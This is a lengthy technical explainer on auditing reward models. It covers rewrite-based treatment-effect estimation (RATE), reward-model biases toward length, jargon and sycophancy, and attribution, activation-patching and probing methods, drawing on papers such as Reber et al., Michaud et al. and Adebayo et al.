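Usually only one of the two versions of an answer exists, so someone has to write the other. Srivastava and colleagues call ideal counterfactuals for text intractable and treat their rewrites as approximations. Their ideal differs slightly from the one Reber and colleagues use, because it lets an edit have its natural consequences for other features. For example, adding a missing fact may lengthen the answer, and any effect of the extra length then counts as part of the effect of the fact. Reber and colleagues' definition requires length to stay fixed. An inspector should choose between the definitions before writing any instructions for the rewrite.

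A language model told to change one thing usually changes other things too. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to shorten a film review, it also removed stray HTML tags. Its rewrites generally had tidier formatting and a slightly more formal tone than the originals. If the value model gives tidier text higher scores, comparing an original with its rewrite measures the combined effect of the requested change and the tidying.

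Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), deals with this by rewriting every answer twice:

1. Label each answer according to whether it has the feature. A classifier can supply the labels if the dataset doesn't include them.
2. Have a language model rewrite the answer to reverse the feature, with an instruction to change nothing else.
3. Have it rewrite the result to restore the feature.
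4. Score both rewrites and subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it. The original's score plays no part.
5. Average the differences separately for answers that began with the feature and answers that began without it.

Let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be the rewrite of $y$ that sets the feature to $w$. The estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{W=1}\Big[r\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big)\Big]$$

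$$\widehat{\text{ATU}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{W=0}\Big[r\big(x, \text{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big)\Big]$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of answers in the two groups. The estimate of the ATE is the average of the two, weighted by group size.

For example, a value model gives a score of 1.0 to a positive film review with typos. The positive tone actually adds 0.5 points to the score. The rewriter always fixes typos, which adds 0.3.

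| Text | Tone | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Positive | Yes | 1.0 |
| First rewrite | Negative | No | 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Second rewrite | Positive | No | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, less than half the true effect. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing the two gives the correct effect, 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5.

A negative review with the same typos would score 0.5 and its positive rewrite 1.3, so a single rewrite gives an effect of 0.8, which is too high. An inspector who rewrote only once would therefore find an ATT of 0.2 and an ATU of 0.8, and might conclude that praise affects the score much more for negative reviews than for positive ones, when all of the difference comes from typo repair. In a sample with equal numbers of each kind, the two errors would cancel in the ATE. With three positive reviews for every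 negative one, the estimated ATE would be 0.35 instead of 0.5.

Something very similar happens in the examples that Reber and colleagues print. One feature they edited in film reviews was whether the text begins with a vowel, which should hardly affect a sensible reward model's score. One review began with "Imagine", was full of scrambled spellings and scored 0.064. The first rewrite began with "Picture", had normal spelling and scored 0.096. The second rewrite went back to "Imagine" and scored 0.095. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the initial vowel lowers the score by 0.032, but the two rewrites differ by only 0.001.

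For length, the paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of long answers to people's questions. Lengthening the four that were originally short raised their scores by 0.029 on average, but the long versions scored only 0.004 more than the versions GPT-4o then shortened again. In one answer about computer drives, about three quarters of the gain from lengthening remained after the text was shortened again, so most of that gain had little to do with length. Eight examples are far too few to estimate an effect, but the two comparisons also gave very different estimates on the full ELI5 data.

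### What has to be true for the errors to cancel

The proof that RATE is unbiased splits an answer into the feature $w$, the properties $z$ that rewriting does not change (such as topic and language), and the properties $\xi$ that rewriting may change (such as spelling and formatting). The proof relies on two assumptions.

The first is that the changeable properties add to the score separately from everything else:

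$$r(x,y) = f(x, w, z) + g(x, \xi)$$

The second assumption is that each rewrite draws new values of $\xi$ from the same distribution, which depends on the rewriter but not on the direction of the edit. Both rewrites then have the same expected $g$, so subtracting their expected scores leaves $f(x,1,z) - f(x,0,z)$, the effect of the feature. The assumptions allow this effect to vary with the topic, so lists may raise the score of a recipe and lower the score of a condolence note.

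Suppose the second assumption fails because the rewriter polishes more when it writes praise. Its polish adds 0.3 to the score of a positive rewrite and 0.1 to the score of a negative one. The first rewrite of the positive review scores 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, the second still scores 1.3, and RATE gives 0.7 instead of 0.5. The extra 0.2 comes from the difference in polish, and it doesn't shrink with more data.

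If the first assumption fails, RATE can produce the same number but be wrong in a different way. For example, the rewriter might polish equally in both directions, while the value model adds 0.3 points for polish in a positive review and 0.1 in a negative one. RATE would again give 0.7. This time 0.7 is the true effect of tone in polished reviews, but not in the reviews with typos that the inspector set out to study. RATE always compares texts in the rewriter's style, and without additivity its estimate applies only to texts in that style.

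The second assumption is likely to fail for length. A language model told to make an answer longer tends to elaborate, which usually adds information, while shortening removes information. The two rewrites then differ in information as well as length, and rewriting twice can't remove the difference in information because it depends on the direction of the edit. Telling the rewriter only to write "longer" therefore mostly tests the effect of adding facts rather than repeating sentences.

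The proof also assumes that $z$ survives both rewrites. In Reber and colleagues' implementation, the rewriter doesn't see the prompt, which they acknowledge could be a problem for complex attributes such as helpfulness. Their printed examples suggest that it is. One helpful answer summarised a conversation about medication for anxiety and scored 0.164. GPT-4o made it unhelpful by reducing it to a few words about pills and talking, which scored 0.047. When asked to make that version helpful, GPT-4o replied with a request for more details, which scored 0.040. The rewriter had no way to recover the lost content, so RATE would record a small negative effect of helpfulness. For three of the seven helpful answers among these examples, the version rewritten to be helpful again scored lower than the unhelpful one.

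Some rewriting instructions make no sense for the text they are applied to. An instruction to change sentiment turned a neutral question about folding clothes to "the same size" into one about "annoyingly the same size". GPT-4o also tended to answer questions instead of rewriting them until Reber and colleagues told it not to, and models with safety training tend to avoid making answers less helpful. A person has to read samples of the rewrites and revise the instructions until the edits work as intended.

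### Where the estimates diverge in practice

Reber and colleagues first tested RATE on DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment, which they treated as a reward model for positive film reviews. Because the classifier is very accurate, they assumed that a review's length has almost no effect on its score, so RATE's estimate of that effect should be close to zero. They built eleven datasets of about 9,100 IMDB reviews each, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews and of long and short ones. The share of positive reviews that were long rose from half in the first dataset to all in the last, where all the negative reviews were short. The difference in average score between long and short reviews grew across the datasets, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

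A second test used ArmoRM, a real reward model, and 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for helpfulness, complexity and three other attributes. As the researchers increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, the simple comparison's estimate of the effect of helpfulness rose. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, and those from the double rewrite varied less than those from the single rewrite.

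These tests are good evidence that RATE isn't misled by correlations in the audit data, but weaker evidence that it measures the size of an effect correctly. In the film-review test, a rewriter that changed nothing would also have produced the correct answer of zero. The HelpSteer test partly guards against this because helpfulness should raise the score, but nobody knows by how much.

The team then measured three leading reward models from RewardBench. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM had a reputation for favouring long answers, but the simple comparison overstated this bias. NCSOFT built the OffsetBias reward model to remove several biases from FsfairX, including length. The RATE estimates indicated that it had removed the length bias but had started to penalise complexity. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalise complexity. The OffsetBias result is perhaps the most useful for an inspector,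 because a developer who measured only length after the repair would have missed the new problem.

The method is also cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Checking the effect against people

A treatment effect measures how much a model relies on a feature, but that reliance may be justified. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewrites to make pairs of answers that differed in length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, with 100 questions for each feature. They scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, and had three people vote on each pair.

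On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random guessing. They did worse than guessing on jargon and vagueness, where disagreement was above 50%. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at 12.6%, even though the models strongly preferred lists, because people preferred them about as often. Someone looking only at effect sizes would have ranked structure among the models' worst faults.

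The jargon result also shows what editing adds to an analysis of the ratings. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers had jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. People favored jargon less in the edited pairs. Raters may have been responding partly to things that accompanied jargon, such as expertise, and the reward models may have learned to reward the jargon itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the difference also arose partly because people notice a feature more easily when it is isolated.

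Their edits sometimes change more than the intended feature, though. The sample pair for length starts with a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version names particular sports, recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. It therefore adds information and jargon as well as length, so a preference for it would be hard to call a length bias. Each feature also has only 100 pairs with human votes, all from single English questions.

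The same kind of pair can be used to repair a model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added the unwanted feature to rejected answers and trained the reward models to keep preferring the chosen ones. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before this training, the models had favored these two features no more than people did, and the training made them favor the features too little, so eliminating the effect on the score is the wrong goal for features like these.

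### Comparing two courses of action

Reward functions for robots and game-playing agents score behaviour, so there is no text to rewrite. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) uses pairs of short action sequences that start from the same state and then diverge, each shown with its average reward. If a car driving straight gets +4 and the same car swerving towards the next lane gets +2, a user can guess that the reward function penalises swerving. Both sequences consist of actions the agent can take, so neither shows an impossible situation, as a gridworld state edited by hand might.

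Their algorithm searches for pairs of sequences that meet six criteria. The two sequences should be short and similar to each other but have very different rewards, and the pair should differ from those already shown. The choice of action should matter in the starting state, and the alternative should be something a policy trained on that reward might do.

They tested this on one learned reward function in a small simulated building with a fire, seven people to rescue and an extinguisher. In place of human users, they trained a neural network on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-chosen features, and measured how well it predicted rewards for pairs it hadn't seen. The best correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was 0.60. Pairs from the search were much more informative than random ones, but a good deal of the reward function remained unexplained, and the result doesn't show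 how much a person would learn.

These pairs are more useful for forming hypotheses than for measuring effects. Swerving changes the car's position, its speed and its distance from the other lane, and any of these could explain the two lost points. The search also favours pairs with large differences in reward, so averaging over them would exaggerate the effect of whatever they have in common.

### What an average effect says about unrated options

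A treatment effect is an average over the options the inspector edited. Suppose a feature adds 0.5 points to 95% of the answers in an audit and subtracts 5 points from the other 5%. Its average effect is about +0.23. If the unrated options resemble the smaller group, this average has the wrong sign for them. Plotting the individual differences, or splitting them by type of prompt, would reveal the smaller group if the audit included any of it. In the simulated feeding task, an average over the training attempts would have missed the fault, which appeared only behind the patient's head.

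The size of the change also matters. RATE treats a feature as present or absent, so it reduces length to "longer" or "shorter". A policy in training can change a feature much more than any of the rewrites did. If one extra paragraph adds only 0.1 points, fifty might add 5, but the measurement doesn't show whether the effect continues at that rate.

A rewriter also can't be told to change a feature that nobody has described, and even a systematic search like Movva and colleagues' leaves some features unlisted. A language model's rewrites stay close to ordinary polished prose, so they are unlikely to include the strange token strings that Christian and colleagues found by searching the scores.

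Measuring a feature's effect on the score requires no human ratings. If some unrated options are available, a rewriter can edit them directly and the value model can score the results, so the inspector doesn't have to extrapolate from rated answers. The inspector does need to be able to tell whether an edit made the intended change. This is easy for tone or formatting, even when nobody can judge the option as a whole, but harder for correctness. The inspector can insert a known error into a long proof that no human has checked and see whether the score falls. But if neither the inspector nor the rewriter can find the errors already in the proof, they can't test the effect of removing them.

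## Tracing a score back to parts of the input and parts of the network

Attribution gives each part of the input, or each part of the network, a number for its share in the score, and the inspector looks for the large numbers. Unlike editing, it doesn't require the inspector to name a feature first. If a pair of asterisks accounted for most of an answer's score, a good attribution method would give them a large number even if nobody had asked about bold text. The usual methods measure different things, however, and an inspector who confuses them can get the direction of an effect wrong.

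### Gradients, occlusion and integrated gradients

Write the input as a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and the score as $r(x)$. For an image the numbers are pixel values. For a text they are the numbers that represent each token inside the network. Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the score with respect to each one:

$$\text{gradient}_j = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_j}(x)$$

This is the rate at which the score would change if $x_j$ changed by a tiny amount and the other inputs stayed fixed. These rates form a saliency map when laid out over an image. They are harder to interpret for text, because a tiny change to the numbers representing a token doesn't usually turn it into another word.

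Occlusion makes a bigger change. The inspector blurs, masks or deletes a region $R$ of the input and measures how much score is lost:

$$\text{occlusion}_R = r(x) - r(x \text{ without } R)$$

Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline $\bar{x}$ that represents the absence of any content, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up the gradients along the way:

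$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - \bar{x}_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_j}\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)\,d\alpha$$

These attributions sum to $r(x) - r(\bar{x})$, the difference in score between the input and the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness.

Suppose a value model scores an answer only by its number of paragraphs. Each of the first four paragraphs adds a point, and each later one subtracts one. The baseline is an empty answer, which scores zero.

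| Paragraphs | Score | Gradient | Occluding the last paragraph | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 6 | 2 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

At six paragraphs, integrated gradients gives length an attribution of +2, which correctly measures how much higher the answer scores than an empty one. Making the answer longer would lower its score, however, so the +2 doesn't show the effect of adding length. At eight paragraphs the attribution is zero, although the score is as sensitive to length as it was at six.

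The gradient has a different weakness, called saturation. If the score levelled off after four paragraphs instead of falling, the gradient at six would be zero even though all four points came from length. Integrated gradients would give +4 here, and avoiding saturation is a large part of the method's appeal.

### A reward for not seeing the goal

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, were to their knowledge the first to apply such methods to learned rewards. They inspected the reward directly because when a trained policy behaves badly, either the reward was wrong or the policy failed to learn it. They trained their reward networks on the true reward, using steps taken by an expert policy, so noisy human raters can't explain what went wrong.

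Their first environment was a small grid in which an agent walks to a goal block, placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it steps onto the goal and 0 otherwise. The reward network takes as input one picture from before the step and one from after it. Computing the true reward requires both pictures, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives, so only the earlier picture shows where the goal was.

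The gradients were far larger for pixels in the later picture than for those in the earlier one, so the network did not seem to be following the true rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a simpler rule, which outputs 0 if a goal is visible after the step and 1 otherwise. This rule is always right on the training data, because the goal disappears only when the agent is standing on it.

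The researchers tested the guess with hand-made pictures that the environment would never produce. With the goal removed, the network's output was close to 1 instead of the correct 0. With two goals and the agent on one of them, it was close to 0 instead of the correct 1. With many goals, it was a large negative number, which suggests that the network was subtracting something for visible goals. The saliency map had narrowed down where to look, but people had to propose the rule, and the evidence for it came from the hand-made pictures.

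They then applied the reward network, without retraining it, to a version of the grid with goals in both corners. Its outputs were wrong nearly everywhere. They were about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Yet a policy trained on these outputs earned almost exactly the same true reward as a policy trained on the true reward. This is probably because stepping onto a goal still hides it, which raises the output, so going to a goal remains the best thing to do.

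Michaud and colleagues imagine a case where the rule would fail, in which an object removes every goal from the grid when the agent touches it. The learned reward would send the agent straight to the object, and the agent would earn a true reward of zero. They didn't run this experiment, but the prediction follows from a rule they had already tested. They couldn't have made it from a map showing only that the later picture mattered.

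### Reading the points off the screen

The second set of experiments used two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it scores a point. Single pixels matter little in these images, so the researchers used occlusion, blurring one region at a time. The reward network was most sensitive to the position of the ball in Breakout, as one would hope, but to the score display in Seaquest.

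The difference comes from timing. Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same step as the reward, so the network only has to detect a change in the digits. Breakout updates its display one step later, which is too late to help. Removing the display made the Seaquest network's outputs very noisy but left the Breakout network's outputs unchanged. Occlusion had correctly predicted which network would be affected.

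It did not predict which reward would still train a good policy. The reward networks had all learned with the display present, and for each game the researchers then trained policies with and without it on screen. Both columns give returns in true reward.

| Game | Score display | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
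| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

The occlusion maps suggested that removing the display would damage the Seaquest reward but not the Breakout one. Relative to the true reward, the Seaquest reward did better without the display. The table gives one figure per condition and no measure of spread, so the improvement may be chance, but the reward clearly held up without its most salient feature. All four learned rewards trained much weaker policies than the true reward did, so the Atari results are a less impressive example of a wrong reward working than the grid was.

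Michaud and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that saliency treats every change in output as equally important, whereas a policy depends mainly on which options score higher than others. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the best policy, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it completely. Similarly, adding the same constant to a text reward model's scores for all answers to a prompt does not change their ranking, so anyone inspecting such a model should attribute the difference between two answers' scores rather than a single score.

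### Checking that the map depends on the model

A saliency map can look convincing and have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this. In one, they replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. In the other, they trained a new classifier to memorise shuffled labels. Either change destroys what the network had learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change too.

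Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. After several blocks of layers had random weights, the outline of a bird was still recognisable in its map, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original. The outline remains because the formula multiplies each gradient by the input, which keeps the image visible whatever the network computes.

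Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of the failures come from the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network may highlight it. They built images that show two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network.

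Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test also gives noisy methods good scores, because two maps of unrelated noise are about as dissimilar as maps can be. Randomising the upper layers leaves much of a network's activity intact, so an accurate map should stay partly the same. When they ranked methods by how well the maps predicted the effect of blurring parts of the image, guided backpropagation beat plain gradients.

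Neither reply justifies using a method whose output doesn't depend on the model. The checks are still useful for catching such methods, but they are a poor way to choose among the rest. Someone inspecting a reward model can also run a more targeted check by training a second model on the same data with the ratings for one feature reversed, as Movva and colleagues did for refusals, and seeing whether the attributions for that feature change.

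### Looking for a cue nobody has suggested

Attribution would be most valuable for finding cues that are missing from the inspector's list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether it can find such cues in image classifiers. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to training images of one class to produce classifiers that verifiably relied on the addition, and they also trained normal classifiers that ignored it.

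When the inspector knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, the maps highlighted it, but they also highlighted it for models that didn't rely on it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one marking only the tag, where a score of 1 means identical. For X-rays used to estimate bone age, gradient maps scored 0.65 for models that relied on the tag and 0.56 for models that didn't. For dog photographs, the maps scored lower for models that relied on the tag (0.71) than for models that didn't (0.76). A bright spot on a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the background blur.

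The team also asked 200 people to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to deploy, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who saw only the model's predictions gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4. Those who saw gradient maps averaged over noisy copies of each image gave it a 3, which was lower but still not a rejection, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. The only group with a median as low as 2 had received the warning and saw results from a method that tests for concepts named in advance.

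Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that a saliency map may contain information people fail to see. For each of three cues, they trained 100 classifiers that relied on it and 100 that didn't, then trained another network to tell the two groups apart from their saliency maps alone. On simple images of shapes, the network was right 72% to 83% of the time for classifiers it had never seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 84% to 90% for images of the affected class that didn't contain the cue.

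So the maps contain more information than people can extract from them. But the detector learned from dozens of classifiers already known to rely on that cue, and an inspector facing an unknown cue has no such examples. The result is more encouraging for known cues. For example, a developer could train reward models with and without a reliance on length and learn how their maps differ.

### Attributions that add up and still mislead

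In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

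Choose any two ways in which the score might respond to a feature near a particular input, for instance rising and falling. If the class of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks are, it contains one model that rises and one that falls, and both give the feature the same attribution. A test based only on the attribution can't separate them. Its worst-case performance obeys

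$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity is its chance of detecting a behaviour that is present and specificity its chance of correctly reporting one that is absent. A coin flip achieves equality.

The proof changes the model's scores away from the input being explained. In the paragraph example, an inspector could keep the scores of all answers with five to seven paragraphs and change only the score of the empty answer. The attribution for length at six paragraphs could then take any value, while the effect of adding or removing a paragraph stayed the same. This change doesn't affect the gradient, which depends only on the model's scores close to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is enough to answer the question perfectly for small enough changes to the input.

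Attribution methods may work better on networks that people actually train than a worst-case theorem implies. Bilodeau and colleagues retrained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method was much use on the three image datasets. The image results are perhaps less damning than they look, since each feature was a single pixel. Michaud and colleagues had more success by blurring whole regions, but also found that integrated gradients performed poorly on the rewards they studied.

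The proposed alternative is simply to change the feature and run the model again, many times if necessary. Suppose the score can change by at most $L$ for each unit of the feature. Then $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ will detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give a 92% chance. For ten features that have to vary together, the same task takes roughly 20,000 trials, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features. Rewriting answers and scoring them again is a version of this remedy, but it again requires choosing which features to vary, which attribution was supposed to make unnecessary.

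*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, has checked the argument. In the toy model of benefit and confident tone, a faithful ranking puts benefit first for the weights (2, 0) and tone first for (0, 2). A ranking that stays the same for both sets of weights must be wrong about one set or leave the two features unranked. An inspector with a single finished model can give up stability, since the ranking only has to describe that model. But the ranking may not hold for the next version, even if the developer trains it on the same ratings.

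### Projecting the network's parts onto the reward head

Attribution can also divide the score among the parts of the network. In a language model, each layer contains an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each token. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. The reward head applies its weights $w_r$ to the final total and adds a constant $b_r$. Since the total is a sum, the score is one too:

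$$r = w_r^\top h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell}\big(w_r^\top \text{attn}^{(\ell)} + w_r^\top \text{mlp}^{(\ell)}\big) + b_r$$

$h_{\text{embed}}$ is the starting value of the stream, $\ell$ runs over the layers, and each term is one component's projection onto the head. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library built around this formula. It can also project the whole stream after any layer, which gives the score the head would produce if applied at that point.

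Nadaf applied this method to about 695 pairs of answers from RewardBench and two reward models with 32 layers each, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. In Skywork, the preferred answer's lead reached half of its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM this happened earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way through on average, and the depth varied more from pair to pair. The last MLP had one of the ten largest projections for at least 192 of every 200 pairs on helpfulness, safety and correctness. An inspector might conclude from these numbers that both models form their judgements in the last few layers.

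### Swapping activations between answers

A projection measures what a component writes directly into the part of the stream that the head reads. It leaves out what later components do with the output. Activation patching measures the total effect, as follows:

1. Run the model on a rejected answer and save the activations of one component.
2. Run it on the preferred answer, but put the saved activations in that component's place.
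3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record how much the score changes.

Noising puts a component's activations from the rejected answer into a run on the preferred one, which tests whether the component is necessary for the high score. Denoising does the reverse and tests whether the component is sufficient to raise the score.

A made-up network with three components shows how far the results can differ. The first component detects a useful fact but records it in a part of the stream that the head doesn't read. The second reads that record and adds 2 points to the score. The third is a backup that also reads the record but adds 2 points only if the second hasn't. Of two answers, one contains the fact and scores 2, and the other lacks it and scores 0.

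| Component | Projection onto the head | Points lost by noising | Points gained by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Writer | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score depends entirely on the detector, even though the detector's projection is zero. The writer accounts for the whole projection, but noising it does not change the score because the backup takes over.

Nadaf ranked all 64 attention and MLP components by the size of their projections and again by the size of their noising effects, for one pair of answers in each of three categories. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

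| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The projections do not predict the patching results. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the largest projections came from the last three MLPs, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. The largest noising effects came from the first MLP, the second MLP and the first attention component, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09 points. Nadaf's explanation is that there is redundancy in the late layers and that nothing downstream can make up for the loss of the early layers, as with the writer and the detector in the example.

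Redundancy can't fully explain the near-zero effects that Nadaf reports for the late MLPs. Only a normalisation step and the head come after the last MLP, so no other component can compensate for a change in its output. Swapping that output should change the score by roughly the difference between its projections for the two answers. Perhaps the projections are large for both answers and cancel out, or the normalisation shrinks them.

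The early effects also look odd, because a change of 30 points is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected answers on helpfulness. Early activations mostly reflect which words are present, so inserting activations from a different answer probably puts the network into a state that no real answer would produce. The library has a check that flags such states.

ArmoRM has 19 objectives, which it weights differently depending on the prompt. The library projects onto their average, so its projections for ArmoRM are only approximate. The size of the disagreement between projections and patching is uncertain, because the tests covered only six pairs in total and only the noising direction. It is still enough to rule out using projections as a substitute for patching, even though projecting one pair takes about ten seconds and patching every component takes about half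 an hour.

Patching also tests a component only on the answers that the inspector supplies, and a component that matters for unusual options may do nothing on ordinary test pairs. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes looking for such components by comparing each neuron's average activity on common and rare inputs, then patching the groups that respond mainly to the rare ones. The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally, but the comparison needs no ratings, so an inspector could try it on unrated options. It would identify parts of the network that become active for those options, but the inspector would still have to find out what those parts represent, for example with probes.

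## Probing hidden activations for a concept and removing it

A probe is a simple classifier, or just a direction, that an inspector fits to a network's hidden activations to test whether a concept can be read from them. Nulling removes the part of the activations along the probe's direction to test whether the score changes. The inspector needs examples of the concept to fit the probe, but can then apply it to any option, rated or not, without rewriting the option.

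### One direction and three cases

The simplest probe is the difference of means. The inspector collects $n_+$ examples that have the concept and $n_-$ that lack it, records the activation $h$ for each, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1:

$$p = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h_i^+ - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j h_j^-\right)$$

The product $p^\top h$ then measures how strongly a new activation points in the concept's direction. Nulling subtracts that component:

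$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component, a smaller $\alpha$ removes part of it, and a larger $\alpha$ reverses it. To remove several directions, the inspector first makes them perpendicular to each other, then subtracts the component along each.

Suppose an answer's activation is (3, 4), where the first number tracks quality and the second tracks a cue.

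| Head | Probe | Score before | Activation after nulling | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 5 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| (1, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the first row the model uses the cue, which supplied two of the five points. In the second row the probe detects the cue just as well, but the model doesn't use it, because the head gives it no weight. In the third row the cue and quality share a direction, and the activation lies entirely along the probe. Nulling that direction removes the whole activation, so the fall from 5 to 0 doesn't show how much of the score came from the cue.

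The third probe can arise in two ways. The examples with the cue may also have been better answers, in which case examples matched on quality would give the correct probe, (0, 1). Or the network may represent the cue and quality along the same direction, in which case no choice of examples will separate them at that layer.

If a linear head with weights $w$ reads the nulled activation directly, a line of algebra shows what nulling does (taking $\alpha = 1$):

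$$w^\top h_{\text{null}} = w^\top h - (w^\top p)(p^\top h) = \big(w - (w^\top p)\,p\big)^\top h$$

The change in score equals how strongly the answer has the concept times the weight the head gives to the concept's direction. A probe measures only the first factor. Nulling at the last layer is also equivalent to replacing the head, so a bad probe can make the score depend on a cue that didn't affect it before. For example, suppose the head is (1, 0), which gives the cue no weight, and the probe is (0.6, 0.8). The new head is (0.64, −0.48), so the model now deducts 0.48 points for each unit of the cue.

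### What an accurate probe shows

A probe's accuracy of 88% is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several. One is to fit the same kind of probe to a network with random weights, because even random activations carry a good deal of information about the input. Another is to randomise the labels, so that only a probe that memorises its examples can do well. The gap between accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is the probe's selectivity, which tends to be high for linear probes and low for more flexible ones. Randomising the labels suits properties of single words, but it is less clear how to apply it to properties of a whole answer, such as tone.

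These comparisons show that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it was useless for the task, but probes could still learn to detect it.

Probes can also mislead about which information a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. It swapped the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects in one image with those from another. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but swapping them no longer changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar mismatch in language models, where many of the features that a probe weighted heavily had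 little effect on the model's behaviour.

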